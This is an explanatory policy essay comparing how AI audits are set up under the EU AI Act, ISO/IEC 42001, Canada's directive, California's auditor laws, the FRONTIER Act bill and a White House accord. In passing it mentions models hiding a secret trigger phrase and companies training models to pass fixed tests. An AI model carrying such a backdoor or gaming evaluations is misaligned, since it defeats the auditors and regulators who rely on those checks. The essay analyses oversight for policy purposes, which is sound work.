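No study has established how deep an audit should go, but lawmakers who require one still have to decide. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers risky uses of AI such as hiring. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, while ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would regulate the developers of the most capable models, and six AI companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. These texts differ in what the auditor has to examine, who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what the public can read afterwards.

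| Rule | What the auditor examines | Who chooses the auditor | Access | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Quality management and technical documents | Nobody, since the company assesses itself | Full, as an insider | Usually a database entry |
| EU AI Act, outside body | The same, with further tests if needed | Usually the company | Documents and data, with the model itself as a last resort | Usually a database entry |
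| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI | The company | Records and staff within the certificate's scope | The certificate |
| Canada's directive | The system, if its impact score is high enough | The department | Not specified | The impact assessment, and the review or a summary |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Whether the company follows its own safety framework | The company | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report |
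| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Whether the framework and controls are good enough | The company, from licensed organisations | The same | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | The company | Not specified | Nothing required |

### Two routes in the European Union

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, but the vendor of the invented hiring tool could still assess it without outside review. The vendor's staff would check its quality management and technical documents against the Act, then confirm that they had built and were monitoring the tool as those documents describe. The company could then sign a declaration of conformity and sell the tool across the EU.

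An outside body has to take part in two main cases. One is biometric software, such as facial recognition, whose developer has not fully applied the official standards. The other is AI in products such as medical devices, which often already need an outside inspection under older product laws.

National authorities designate these outside bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies. A public regulator instead assesses biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities. A notified body can examine the training and test data and run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. It can demand the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. This restriction protects trade secrets, but an assessor may need white-box access to discover that the other evidence was insufficient, for example if the model has a secret trigger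 phrase.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and how they prepared it, look for biases and gaps, and use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. Under such a rule, the developers of the American health-care program would have had to write down that they were using cost as a measure of need, and an assessor could have questioned that choice. The Act sets no numerical limit for bias, and under the first route only the developer assesses the system.

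Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies released a draft standard on quality management for comment in October 2025 and were also working on one about bias. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties would apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the standards were late.

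### What an ISO certificate establishes

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. If the hiring-tool vendor holds a certificate, a certifier has found that the vendor assesses the risks of its AI, puts named people in charge and corrects problems, at least in the part of the business that the certificate covers. The tool could still favour men, because the standard does not certify the model itself.

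The certifier first visits to check documents and readiness, then returns to test whether staff follow the procedures. Shorter checks follow each year, and the company needs a full new audit after three years. This process would probably catch a vendor that had stopped its bias tests in March, if the certifier happened to sample those records, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to run the tool.

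ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including their auditors' competence and how they calculate the length of an audit. It builds on a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which certifiers consider factors such as a client's size, complexity, number of sites and risks. Rules on time make it harder for a certifier to win business by offering a very quick audit, but they don't ensure that the certifier spends that time on the right system.

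National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these standards, but a certifier can operate without accreditation. Before relying on the vendor's certificate, a supermarket should therefore find out who issued it and what part of the vendor's business it covers.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's directive comes closest to matching the depth of review to the stakes. Before a federal department automates a decision about the public, it answers a questionnaire on topics including the people affected, the data and how reversible the decision is. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum.

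| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None required | Software may make it |
| II | 26% to 50% | At least one expert | Software may make it |
| III | 51% to 75% | At least one expert | A person must make it |
| IV | 76% to 100% | At least two experts | A person must make it |

The experts can be academics, officials from another public body or hired contractors. A department can also meet the requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

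A department can take 15% off its score if it earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards. For example, a raw score of 28% puts a system at level II, but the deduction lowers it to level I, where the department no longer needs an expert. The department answers the questions about safeguards itself, so it could avoid an outside check on its answers by rating itself generously. Departments must publish their answers, so outsiders can object.

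The score determines how many experts, if any, review the system, but not how thoroughly they review it. One reviewer could spend a day on a level III system and another could spend a month.

### State laws on auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free of the assessed company's control. The auditors may accept market-rate fees from that company if payment does not depend on the result. The Office of Sen.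 Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

An early version of the bill offered developers a much stronger reason to take part. It would have let private organisations certify models, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A certificate from a lenient organisation would have given the developer the same protection as any other. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

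The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may carry out a "covered" audit without registering. Members of the public will also be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the register, according to CalMatters. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law covers assessments of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A campaign group that tests a public website on its own initiative, as Global Witness did with Facebook, would therefore probably not have to register.

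Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publication, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills.

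Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed California's laws because they would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws and asked Congress for national requirements. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards future requirements for audits.

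### Compliance and adequacy in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit for developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The thresholds apply to the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
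| Required | A compliance audit every year | The compliance audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation with a report at least every six months |

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, mainly incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. Suppose the framework promises a test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test is too easy to reveal much. The yearly auditor could confirm that the company ran the test and report full compliance. The licensed assessor would also have to judge whether the test was good enough.

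Federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the frameworks companies write, but the standard for adequacy is vague. A developer passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A model with enormous expected benefits could therefore pass despite a considerable risk of catastrophe, and assessors have little experience from which to estimate the benefits or the risk.

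Both audits would involve broad access, including to unredacted documents, though the yearly auditor might have to read these on the company's premises without taking copies. A licensed assessor would have to disclose in the report any important restrictions the company placed on their access. The assessment would also cover models the company uses only internally.

The licensed assessor would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not hide a bad one. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a redacted version. The company would have to describe and justify the redactions, and officials could challenge them. If new information later invalidated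 a favourable finding, the assessor would have to report that within seven days. This is one of the few provisions in these rules that directly address audits going out of date.

The bill is less clear about the yearly audit. One clause entitles officials to a redacted copy of the report, while another requires companies to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

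Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A very large developer that refused access for a year could therefore owe $365 million, more than 600 times the maximum fine in New York City for failing to publish a hiring audit for as long.

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord of 29 September 2026: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

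SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. The companies will write those standards themselves, and an auditor who started work immediately might have no finished standards to audit against. The audits have no completion deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

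Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. The same firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. The late deadline for standards makes this more likely, because a company could ask its new auditor to help write the standards. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may offer them, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

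### Fixed requirements or the auditor's judgement

Lawmakers can specify what an auditor must do or leave much of it to the auditor's judgement. A regulator can tell whether a company has met specific requirements, such as New York City's formula for auditing hiring tools, so these are easier to enforce than the broad duties in the EU's Digital Services Act.

But fixed requirements go out of date, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become too high. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold. The bill requires officials to consider such advances when they review the thresholds every two years, but it lets them only raise the thresholds. Lowering one would take another act of Congress. The spending threshold has the same weakness, because a company that spent $900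 million in three years would need no audit, whatever its model could do.

Another reason for flexibility is that the science is unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A test written into law now could measure the wrong thing, and companies would have an incentive to train their models to pass it.

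Auditors with more discretion can change their tests as models change. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both provide this discretion by having applicants propose their own methods. But companies may then hire whoever proposes the easiest methods.

The FRONTIER Act's main defence against this is licensing. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In the second case, the organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give organisations a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many.

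However, revocation may come too late, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient assessor could work for years before a failure exposed it. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Injured people or their families could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection may encourage cautious firms to enter a risky market, but it removes one reason for auditors to be careful.

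The bill would let officials order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, which could help them catch lenient assessors sooner. If a second organisation found serious faults that the first had missed, the department would have evidence before anyone was hurt. How well this worked would depend on how often officials used the power and whether enough qualified organisations existed to give a second opinion. Congress's own auditors would have to report every year on the size and independence of the assessment market.

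Lawmakers can specify what an auditor can access, how independent she must be from the company and what she must publish, and leave the choice of tests to her. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this pattern, but it lets the developer pick the assessor. The other rules for companies also allow this, apart from the EU's exception for police and immigration systems. A company can look for the most lenient licensed assessor, so a regulator has to set the licensing standard high enough that even that assessor does adequate work.
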